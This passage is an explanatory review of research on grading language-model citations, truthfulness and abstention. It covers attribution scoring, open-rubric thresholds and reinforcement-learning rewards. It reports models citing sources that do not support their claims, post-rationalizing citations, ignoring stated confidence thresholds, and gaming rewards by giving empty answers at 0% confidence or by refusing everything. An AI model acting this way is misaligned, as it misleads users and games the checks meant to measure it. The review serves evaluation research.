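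| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | About 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | About 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | About 23% |

With search, both models almost stopped inventing references. But search barely changed how often GPT-5.2 Thinking cited a real reference that didn't support the claim. Such a reference is arguably worse for readers than an invented one, because they have to read the paper to notice the problem, not just follow the link.

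Claude cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT more often found research papers, many of which were PDFs that the models couldn't open from the links. The researchers think this probably explains the difference between the two models. A research paper is often a better source than an encyclopedia article about it, but a model can raise its attribution score by citing the article, which it can read.

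### Bad sources and conflicting sources

Attribution scoring does not penalize a model for relying on bad sources. The hat-selling system in Evans and colleagues' example would pass if it cited the seller's own page for its false claim about ultraviolet light.

A model can also choose a source because it agrees with the answer the model already had, and if it searches enough pages, it can usually find such a source even when the answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the pages on a topic repeat a misconception, and a model with the same misconception looks through 20 of them. Assuming for simplicity that the pages are independent, the chance that at least one agrees with the model is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 pages, it is over 99%.

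The AIS definition permits this because the system itself supplies the passages P. A grader could instead take P to be everything the search returned and check whether those pages together support the claim. That would expose the one page in twenty, but the grader would need a record of the search.

Sources may also conflict. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. A reply with either date passes if it cites the page that gives that date. If a reply cites both pages for one date, it is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong to say "according to these pages", and annotators would probably disagree. The most helpful reply gives both dates and cites the source of each. That reply is fully attributable, but SimpleQA's grading instructions count a list of possible answers as incorrect.

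Naming the source in the sentence also changes what the model is claiming. If the authority's website still lists the former chair, "According to the authority's website, the chair is X" is true with the old name, even though someone else now holds the post. This wording is more honest than a flat statement and lets readers judge the source for themselves. But if graders always accepted it as true, a model could avoid being wrong by starting every sentence this way. When the user has asked about the world, the grader should still check whether the underlying claim is true.

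### When the model knows better

Suppose a nurse asks a model for the maximum dose of a drug and gives it a leaflet in which a misprint has made the figure ten times too high. Under the rules of FACTS Grounding, a reply that repeats the figure passes, and one that gives the correct dose from memory fails. The nurse needs a reply that repeats the figure and warns that it looks like a misprint, but the judges could fail that reply too, because the warning relies on outside knowledge.

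The strict rule still makes sense for many tasks. A lawyer who wants a summary of a witness statement doesn't want the model to correct the witness. A test of retrieval products by do Rosario and colleagues also showed that models' memories are often much less reliable than the documents.

Whether a model should trust the document depends on how sure it is of its own answer. Suppose documents are right 98% of the time, a model's memory is right 60% of the time, and the errors are independent. Only the document is right in 0.98 × 0.4 = 39.2% of cases, and only the memory is right in 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2%. So when just one of them is right, it is the document about 97% of the time. But if the model is justifiably 99.9% sure of its own answer, the same calculation shows that when just one is right, it is the memory about 95% of the time. A test that forbids outside knowledge can't reward a model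 for telling these situations apart.

### Citations added afterwards

A supporting citation doesn't prove that the model used the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates this with a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document. There are three possibilities:

- The model took the answer from the document, so the citation is faithful.
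- The model already knew the answer and then found a document that agreed. The citation is correct but "post-rationalized".
- The model already knew the answer and cited a document that merely mentions Berlin. The citation is post-rationalized and wrong.

The AIS test fails only the last of these. That is fine for a reader who just wants to check the fact, since the page supports it either way, but it matters when the facts change. A model that answers from memory and adds a link afterwards may keep giving the old chair's name after the port authority updates its page. A grader can test for this by editing the page and checking whether the answer changes.

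Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to fix the problem. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared AI search agents with their base models. The agents had been trained with rewards for answers that matched a reference. One agent, Search-R1, post-rationalized 1.2 percentage points less often than its base model on one set of questions (95% confidence interval −6.9 to 4.2) and 4.3 points more often on another (−0.5 to 9.7). Both differences could easily be due to chance, and overall the training had no effect distinguishable from zero. This isn't surprising, because the agents' rewards didn't depend on whether the cited passage had produced the answer.

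### Two marks for every claim

A grader can avoid choosing between the source and the world by giving each claim one mark for support and another for truth. In the port authority case, the marks would be:

| Reply | Does the cited page support it? | True on 1 September? |
|---|---|---|
| The new name, citing the announcement | Yes | Yes |
| The old name, citing an official page that nobody updated | Yes | No |
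| The old name, citing a page dated 2019 | No | No |
| The new name by a lucky guess, citing an unrelated page | No | Yes |
| An invented name, with an invented link | No | No |

These marks resemble the earlier grid of truth and evidence, but a cited page is only a rough substitute for the evidence the model actually used.

The two marks are most useful when the grader reports how they combine. Suppose two systems each make 100 claims, 90 of them supported and 90 of them true.

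| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | 90 | 80 |
| Supported but false | 0 | 10 |
| Unsupported but true | 0 | 10 |
| Unsupported and false | 10 | 0 |

A reader who opens every citation will catch all of System A's false claims and none of System B's. System A's developers need to stop it from making things up, while System B's developers need to get it to use better sources and cite them more carefully. Averages of 90% for support and 90% for truth would not show these differences.

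FACTS already publishes a different pair of marks for its questions about images. One records whether a reply includes the essential facts, and the other whether it avoids contradicting known facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have similar overall accuracy (46.9% and 44.1%), but Gemini includes the essential facts more often (67.7% against 59.9%) and GPT-5 avoids contradictions more often (64.7% against 58.8%).

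If a benchmark needs a single score, the scoring can reasonably depend on who chose the source. When the user supplies a document and asks what is in it, the model shouldn't lose points for the document's errors. When the system picks its own pages to answer a question about the world, a bad choice is the system's mistake, so truth should count for more.

### The cost, and whose sources count

Marking truth as well as support takes much more work. A grader can check support by reading the cited page, but checking truth requires a gold answer or research into the claim. HalluHard checked up to 1,500 claims per model in each of three subjects. If a person spent five minutes researching each claim, 4,500 claims would take 375 hours per model. A random sample of 400 would take about 33 hours and still estimate a 10% error rate to within about 3 percentage points, if the claims are independent.

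It takes less work to use short questions that already have gold answers and ask the model for a citation as well. The grader then compares the answer with the gold answer and reads only the cited page. Do Rosario and colleagues already had the gold answers and the documents. If they had given two marks instead of a fixed deduction for true answers that the documents didn't contain, each buyer could have decided how much such answers mattered.

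The more basic objection, which is largely right, is that marking an answer for truth only moves the judgement to which sources are good. For the memory questions in FACTS, Cheng and colleagues had annotators reject an answer if "reliable online sources" contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if sources disagreed. Every answer also needed a supporting Wikipedia page. An answer therefore counts as true on this test only when sources the annotators trusted support it.

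Still, a benchmark's sources have some advantages over a model's. The benchmark's makers choose them before seeing the replies, so they can't pick a page because it agrees with a particular model. They also use the same sources for every model, and if they publish those sources, outsiders can dispute a gold answer.

Their choice limits which questions can be included, though. Requiring a Wikipedia page excludes facts that only a trade journal or a local newspaper has covered. Rejecting disputed answers also removes the questions on which the choice of source matters most. If the port authority's website and a local newspaper disagreed about whether the new chair had taken office, the FACTS annotators would have to drop the question, but a user who asked it would still need an answer.

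## Do models follow a scoring rule stated in the question?

Most benchmark makers don't tell the model how its answers will be scored, so a model that would be more careful under a heavy penalty has no reason to change its behaviour. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which state how the grader will score errors and abstentions. This works only if models act on the rule. The four leading models they tested did so to some extent, but other researchers have found several models, most of them smaller, that barely changed their behaviour.

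### One extra line

Kalai and colleagues added the rule in square brackets after each question in their experiment. For a threshold of 75%, the rule is to abstain if the probability of being correct is below 75%, and an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. The model's best strategy is then the same as under an error penalty of L = 3. When only accuracy counts, the rule is never to abstain and to make a best guess.

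The confidence threshold and the penalty stated in a question have to agree. Moon noticed that the 2025 preprint paired a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2 points instead of 3. A penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above 67% confidence, so a model that was 70% sure would have received contradictory instructions.

Kalai and colleagues prefer a stated rule to a hidden penalty mainly because the harm from an error depends on the situation. Under a hidden penalty, a model has to guess how seriously the examiner takes errors, and a wrong guess loses points even if the model judges its own knowledge perfectly. A stated rule also lets a cautious model guess when the examiner wants guesses. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, its abstentions on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so most of its usual abstentions were well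 judged.

Examiners can also ask the same question with several different penalties to see whether a model adjusts. Because the rule is only one line, they can add it to benchmarks that developers already care about instead of building new ones.

### Four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each question without a rule and with stated thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. (There is some doubt about one of the models, because *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, a guide to the code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.)

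The experiment tested which kind of scoring would give a developer a reason to adopt the consistency check described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the check lowered all four models' accuracy. With a stated penalty of L = 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The table shows the scores with stated rules, in points per 100 questions.

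| Model | L = 0 | L = 0, with check | L = 1 | L = 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

The check helped every model at every stated penalty, including 3 and 9. But at L = 0, where the model must always answer, Kalai and colleagues used a different version in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The ordinary version would have produced abstentions that earned nothing.

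The check helped more when the penalty of L = 1 was hidden. It raised GPT-5's score by 23 points, compared with 12 when the penalty was stated. So the penalty gives developers a reason to use the check even when the question doesn't state it. Stating the penalty also helped the models decide better when to answer, which left fewer errors for the check to catch.

The next table shows this benefit for the models without the check. The hidden scores come from the models' ordinary answers. The hidden scores at L = 3 and L = 9 are approximate because they were calculated from rounded figures. Moon quotes the stated scores at L = 3 and L = 9 from the Nature paper's extended data.

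| Model | L = 1, hidden | L = 1, stated | L = 3, hidden | L = 3, stated | L = 9, hidden | L = 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | −13 | −5 | −181 | −150 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | −83 | −31 | −347 | −134 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | −92 | −17 | −374 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | −53 | −20 | −233 | −101 |

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and stating the rule improved every score. At L = 9 it cut the losses of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 by more than half, though Gemini 3 Pro's fell by only about a sixth.

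Still, every model would have scored better at L = 3 and L = 9 by never answering. The scores at L = 9 imply that at most 75% to 80% of the answers each model gave were right, although the instruction was to answer only when more than 90% confident. Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to overconfidence. The models may instead have estimated their chances of being right fairly well but not raised their confidence threshold for answering as far as the rule required.

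### Penalties of up to 100 points

Wang and colleagues found much less adjustment. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K. The instructions gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and the penalty for a wrong answer varied from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 99% confident. But the models abstained about as rarely at the highest penalties as at the lowest, and their stated confidence hardly changed.

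GPT-5-nano showed the clearest mismatch between stated confidence and decisions to answer, on GPQA. At penalties of 10 or more, a model should be at least 91% sure before it answers. GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was about 68%, but it answered almost every question. Only 0.5% of its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence.

Adding an instruction to use this confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. But both versions of the prompt also included the instruction "Provide your best answer in your own words", which could easily have encouraged the model to answer. The model also had to work out the threshold from the penalty, whereas Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold directly. The experiment is good evidence that announcing a large penalty isn't enough, but weaker evidence that these models can't follow a threshold at all.

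### Paying for "I don't know"

*I-CALM* tests a prompt that also offers points for abstaining. If a right answer earns R points, a wrong one loses L and an abstention earns G, answering is better when the probability of being correct is above

(G + L)/(R + L).

The researchers tried extreme values on GPT-5-mini with questions from PopQA, many of which are about obscure people and things. Whenever the model abstained, they asked for its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

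| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering is better above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have led GPT-5-mini to withhold nearly all its answers, but it made almost no difference. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a large effect, but a smaller one than it should have. The model still gave 68% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones, even though "I don't know" would always have earned at least 39 points more. It evidently responded to the offer of a reward without working out which choice would score higher.

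The full I-CALM prompt also asks for the model's confidence and lists five principles, one of which is "Do not make assumptions without evidence". With payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.4, GPT-5-mini answered 56% of the questions. It withheld 64% of its wrong answers and only 19% of its right ones, so its abstentions were fairly well aimed. Each part of the prompt mattered:

- Without the payoffs, the model answered 76% of the questions, and more of its answers were wrong.
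- Without the principles, it answered 68%, and again more of its answers were wrong.
- Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25% and withheld many more right answers.

In 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set, the full version of the prompt was the best of the three tested at withholding wrong answers without also withholding right ones. This helps anyone who wants fewer false answers, but a model that behaves almost the same at thresholds of 70% and 99.4% isn't following the threshold.

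### Naming the reply matters more than the number

Moon separated the effect of the threshold from that of the words around it. The main tests used 500 short questions and the 12 small open models mentioned earlier, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters and come from the OLMo, Tülu and SmolLM families. Moon also ran some of the tests on eight more open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The prompts used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, several rewordings of it, and an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates for the 12 smaller models.

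| Instruction | Abstentions |
|---|---|
| No rule | 4% |
| 75% threshold, wording of Kalai and colleagues | 20% |
| The same wording, with a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
| 75% threshold, with a 3-point penalty for mistakes | 24% |
| 75% threshold, with the points for every kind of reply and "I don't know" as the way to abstain | 35% |
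| No threshold, but an instruction to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know | 55% |
| No threshold, with the "I abstain" line | 54% |
| 75% threshold, wording of Kalai and colleagues, with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Five of these instructions state the same 75% threshold without the "I abstain" line, and their abstention rates ranged from 9% to 35%. A plain instruction to admit ignorance, with no number, produced more abstentions than any of these five.

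The threshold itself had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the "I abstain" line and by 5.5 points without it, when the rate should have risen. With the line, the 12 models already abstained on 93% of questions at the 50% threshold, which left little room for an increase. But four of the other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions in that format, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

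The jump from 20% to 91% came from offering these models a particular reply, so a benchmark that reported only that jump would overstate how well they follow a stated scoring rule. The effect also varies a lot between models. When I-CALM simply told models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5-mini answered 29%, and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%.

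Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstaining may matter more than the size of the reward. That would explain why GPT-5-mini responded to a reward in *I-CALM* while the models Moon tested didn't respond to changes in the reward's size. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-mini did respond when the reward rose from 0.4 to 40. However, such a large increase is very different from moving a threshold between 50% and 90%.

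### Tests of threshold compliance

To follow a stated threshold, a model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon devised several tests of whether models do this.

The simplest test is that a model shouldn't answer more questions when the threshold rises. Without the "I abstain" line, the 12 models failed this test on average.

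A stricter test compares the model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds. Suppose a model declines to say when a bridge opened when the threshold is 50%. If it is following the rule, it estimates that its best answer has no more than a 50% chance of being right, so it should also decline when the threshold is 90%. If it gives a date at 90%, it can't be comparing the same probability with both thresholds.

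Moon ran this test at five thresholds from 50% to 99%. On average, the models made inconsistent decisions on 13.5% of questions without the extra line and 2% with it. The worst model without it, the final version of OLMo 3 7B, was inconsistent on 40.1% of questions. This doesn't mean that 40.1% of its decisions were wrong, because the stated threshold might change how likely the model thinks its answer is, and slightly different wording can change a borderline decision.

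But a model can pass both tests by ignoring the threshold, since one that always answers, or always abstains, never contradicts itself. Moon therefore also showed each model a question, its own earlier answer, a stated probability that this answer was correct, and the rule. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstains when it is 90%.

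Moon's measure of this is 1 for a model that always switches as it should and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 models averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, so some models could apply the rule in the abstract but not to an answer of their own. Among the other open models, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 even with the question and answer present. Yet when they had to judge their own chances, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by only about 3 points.

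The models' stated confidence was also weakly related to whether they answered. They answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

The total score can't replace these tests. All 12 models scored below zero at L = 3, but they got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when told to guess, so their scores could reflect ignorance as well as bad decisions about when to answer. OLMo 2 32B scored about 33 points per 100 questions at L = 3 because it knew more, even though it didn't adjust to the rule. It abstained on 40% of questions at the 50% threshold and 37% at the 90% threshold.

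### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply a threshold, a separate program can do it. The model answers every question and estimates its chance of being right, and the program shows the answer only if the estimate is high enough. Raising the threshold then can't increase the share of questions answered, but the score may still be bad if the estimates are inaccurate.

Wang and colleagues tried this using the confidence their ten models stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, it improved every model's score, but all ten stayed below zero because they were too confident in wrong answers. On GPQA, it brought a few models to zero or just above. On GSM8K, where the models rarely made mistakes, it made little difference.

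Moon got better estimates by asking each model whether its own answer was true and measuring the probability it gave to "true". Moon then corrected these estimates using questions with known answers. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line for the 12 smaller models. Scores are approximate points per 100 questions.

| Threshold | Answered, outside threshold | Score, outside threshold | Answered, "I abstain" line | Score, "I abstain" line |
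|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 18 | 7% | 5 |
| 75% | 17% | 5 | 9% | 3 |
| 90% | 4% | 1 | 8% | −5 |

The outside threshold was clearly better at 50%, mainly because the program showed many more answers. At 75%, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even the best of these scores is far below the 47 points a program would earn by showing every right answer and no wrong ones.

The correction is essential, but it doesn't always carry over to new questions. Without it, the estimates produced a score of about −40 at the 75% threshold. When Moon made the correction using trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, the program showed too many answers and scored below zero. Making the correction on PopQA and applying it to trivia questions worked better. It clearly beat the "I abstain" line at 50%, with no clear difference at 75%. A hospital using this method would therefore need questions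 with known answers that closely resemble the ones its staff ask, and enough of them. For OLMo 3 at the 75% threshold, 100 questions were too few to beat always abstaining, while 200 were just enough.

Taking the decision whether to answer away from the model isn't always better. *I-CALM* ranked answers by stated confidence and kept as many as the model had given under the full prompt. This separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the model's own decisions did for GPT-5-mini, but worse for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B.

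### Why the findings differ

Moon's test of four small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified provides the most direct comparison with frontier models. None of the small models abstained detectably more at the 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas the four frontier models did on the original SimpleQA. The small models' scores were also mostly much worse. The final version of OLMo 3 7B abstained on 88% of the questions at the 75% threshold, but all 24 of its answers were wrong.

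Model size probably explains part of the difference. In three model families, Moon found that the larger model responded more to the threshold when it received the probability directly. Training in step-by-step reasoning might also help, but the evidence is weak. When Moon raised the threshold from 75% to 90% for OLMo 3 Think, a small reasoning model, its abstention rate rose by 3 percentage points on 100 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

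Size doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash responded so little to the penalty in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The type of question may matter, since a model can often detect that it lacks information about an obscure politician but may not detect a mistake in a long calculation. Wang and colleagues also put the penalty in the system prompt, while Kalai and colleagues put the rule next to the question. Nobody has yet tested the same models on the same questions with both prompts.

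Frontier models also haven't taken Moon's stricter tests. Their abstention rates rose with the threshold, but they may still have answered some questions at 90% that they had declined at 50%. Kalai and colleagues asked every question at each threshold, so they could check this with the replies they already have. Adding the "I abstain" line for these models could also show how much of their caution depends on the wording. All four date from 2025, so newer models may follow the rule better. Long answers are also untested, and a threshold is harder to apply to them because each claim has its own chance of being right.

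### Users rarely state a penalty

Chatbot users hardly ever state a scoring rule, such as losing 3 points for a wrong answer, when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without such a rule are closer to real use.

The objection is weaker for businesses. A hospital or law firm could choose a threshold once and put it in its assistant's system prompt, and an open-rubric test would show which models follow it. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a rule in the system prompt may have little effect, so the test should place the rule there, as the business would.

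Ordinary users sometimes set a threshold in everyday words, such as "only tell me if you're sure", and models can fail to follow that too. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

For everyone else, the objection is serious. A model could follow every stated rule and still guess whenever no rule is stated. Kalai and colleagues want models to tell an exam from an ordinary conversation, as students do, but a benchmark that always states a rule does not test how a model behaves in conversation. Developers who relied only on such benchmarks would have little reason to improve that behaviour.

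Benchmark makers should therefore also ask each question without stating the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues point out that such questions could test whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, if the hidden penalty suits the context. Anyone who disagrees with the penalty can rescore the same replies with a different one.

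## Does training on these scores teach models when to abstain?

Stating a scoring rule in the question has a limited effect on many models. Training small open models on the rule greatly reduces their false answers, but a model that has learned to abstain under one penalty often doesn't adjust to another. A separate program that hides doubtful answers often works at least as well as this training.

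### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, researchers call a reply's score its reward, and almost any scoring rule can serve as one. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same question.
2. A grader gives each reply its reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward.
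4. It makes replies above the average more likely and replies below it less likely.

Suppose a model writes four replies, one of which is "I don't know". A three-way reward, the same as the L = 1 rule, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows how far the abstention's score is above or below the average for the four replies.

| The other three replies | Binary reward | Three-way reward |
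|---|---|---|
| None right | 0 | +0.75 |
| One right | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Two right | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| All right | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Under the binary reward, an abstention never scores above average. Training makes abstentions rarer whenever another reply is right and has no effect on them otherwise, so they tend to disappear. Under the three-way reward, training makes abstaining more likely when fewer than half of the answers are right. This is the 50% threshold for L = 1, and the model can learn it without stating its confidence.

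### Three-way rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared these two rewards in *TruthRL*. (A different Wei led the work on SimpleQA.) They trained two small open models on questions from CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The figures are percentages of all questions, averaged over the four sets.

| Model | Binary: right | Binary: wrong | Binary: coverage | Three-way: right | Three-way: wrong | Three-way: coverage |
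|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 52.2 | 47.7 | 99.9 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 36.7 | 63.3 | 100 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 47.9 | 50.1 | 98.0 | 37.6 | 14.6 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 28.6 | 70.6 | 99.2 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 31.5 |

Compared with the binary reward, the three-way reward lost 6 to 10 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 29 to 58 wrong ones, which is worthwhile at any error penalty above about 0.3. The models were also reasonably good at abstaining on questions they would otherwise have got wrong. With documents, the three-way Llama model answered 63.2% of questions, giving 44 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions. If the binary model had withheld answers at random to reach the same coverage, it would have given about 33 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

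Llama also answered less often when the reward for abstaining was higher. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, it answered 85%, 76% and 66% of CRAG questions. The three-way training did not harm performance on school mathematics, which was not in the training data. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

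### Rewards for stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to give a confidence with every answer. Their reward was the repaired score, which gives one point for a right answer and always subtracts the Brier penalty. They trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question comes with paragraphs to read. They removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer.

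The next table compares this reward with a binary one and with a version that uses the logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier penalty. It lists repaired scores per 100 questions, calculated from the published accuracies and Brier penalties.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: score | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: calibration error | Six other sets: score |
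|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53% | −13 | 53.3% | 40% | 12 |
| Binary | 63.0% | 37% | 26 | 53.9% | 46% | 8 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 3% | 41 | 56.2% | 21% | 35 |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 59.5% | 7% | 37 | 53.6% | 21% | 32 |

These models had to answer every question, so their coverage was 100%, and their error rates on HotpotQA were almost the same (37.0% with the binary reward and 37.9% with the Brier term). The Brier term helps afterwards, when a user or a program ignores low-confidence answers. Filtering this way would help little with the binary model, which stated 90% to 100% confidence nearly every time. On the other question sets, answers the binary model gave with 80% to 90% confidence were right only about 30% of the time.

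Asking the binary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37% to 34%, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Calibration got worse on questions unlike those in training, although the 21% error was still less than half of the binary model's.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic score alone. To avoid its incentive to give deliberately wrong answers, they had the model write its answer first and rewarded only the confidence it stated afterward. After training on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B's calibration error fell from 35% to 2%, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. The model answered every question, so it still got about 37% wrong. They did not train a binary version for comparison.

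Transfer to other subjects was uneven. The calibration error fell from 45% to 11% on medical exam questions but stayed at about 29% on common-sense questions, though there the model's confidence became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Perfect scores for wrong answers

The Napoleon problem, in which a model gives an answer with 0% confidence, also occurs in real training. When Damani and colleagues removed the point for correctness and based the reward on the Brier score alone, the model began giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. It received no Brier penalty, even though its accuracy fell to zero.

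The logarithmic reward can cause the same collapse even with a point for correctness. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next one. It may also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the Brier term predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, while the one trained with the logarithmic term gave the invalid answer nearly every time and got none right. But on HotpotQA, the logarithmic version kept trying to answer. A deliberately wrong answer would have scored better whenever the model was less than about 65% sure, but it evidently didn't learn this in training.

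Yu and colleagues used the method of Bani-Harouni and colleagues to train a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA. The model then answered fewer questions, declining 34.5% of those in HotpotQA and 27.6% of those in NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches. Yu and colleagues counted every refusal as incorrect.

These refusals were much better aimed on HotpotQA than on NQ-Open. On HotpotQA, the model got 24.6% of questions right and about 41% wrong. A version with a binary reward got 30.7% right and at most 69% wrong. On NQ-Open, the figures were 19.3% right and about 53% wrong, against 42.0% right and at most 58% wrong for the binary version. The logarithmic model therefore gave about 23 fewer right answers per 100 NQ-Open questions and avoided at most 5 wrong ones. (The comparison is rough, because Yu and colleagues scored one reply per question from this model and 16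 from the binary one.)

A refusal with 0% confidence gets a perfect logarithmic score, which may be why the model refused so often. The method rewards only the confidence, but changing a model's weights to improve its confidence can also change its answers. This doesn't always happen, since accuracy hardly changed in the models that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained.

### Rewards that depend on a stated threshold

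A hospital and a quiz writer need different thresholds, so a model that could serve both would be convenient. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen3-14B to follow whatever threshold, t, the prompt stated. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention earned 0. They trained the model on 504 TriviaQA questions with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at two new thresholds, 65% and 85%. They also trained a comparison version with the same prompts but a reward that always used 75%.

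The table shows results for TriviaQA, averaged over the two test thresholds. All the columns are per 100 questions.

| Qwen3-14B | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, threshold in the prompt | 45 | 34 | 79 | −14.1 |
| Reward always uses 75% | 32 | 14 | 46 | −2.7 |
| Reward uses the stated threshold | 21 | 6 | 28 | 0.9 |

Using the stated threshold in the reward looks better than always using 75%, but Terven and colleagues trained each version three times, and the fixed 75% did better in one of the three. The model also didn't learn to adjust to the threshold. When the stated threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions it answered fell by only about 2 points, and it fell by as much when the reward ignored the threshold. On NQ-Open, the model trained on the stated threshold answered 10% of the questions and got nearly half of them wrong, so it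 would have scored better by never answering.

Terven and colleagues compared this kind of reward with a binary one in an earlier round of training but reported only the total scores. At thresholds of 60% and 80%, Qwen3-14B scored 3.4 per 100 TriviaQA questions with the threshold reward and −13.3 with the binary reward. On NQ-Open, the scores were −3.7 and −34.7. Two smaller models also scored much higher with the threshold reward.

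### When every reply is the same

GRPO's four steps help explain why a threshold is hard to learn. Suppose a model replies to a question eight times and never abstains. At a threshold of 60%, a right answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6. At 90%, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The gap between right and wrong is 1 point in both cases, so the two thresholds have the same effect once the program subtracts the average. The size of the penalty matters only when a group of replies contains both answers and abstentions.

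If all eight replies are abstentions, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that has begun to abstain on everything can therefore get stuck, because it never tries an answer that might be right. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Che and colleagues that traces such collapses to vanishing learning signals. In that account, the part of training meant to keep a model close to its original behaviour fades too.

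Training on example replies can also make a model abstain far too often. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained one version of a model to imitate "I don't know" replies to every question the original had failed in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, this version abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%, while the original had solved 83.0%.

### One extra line

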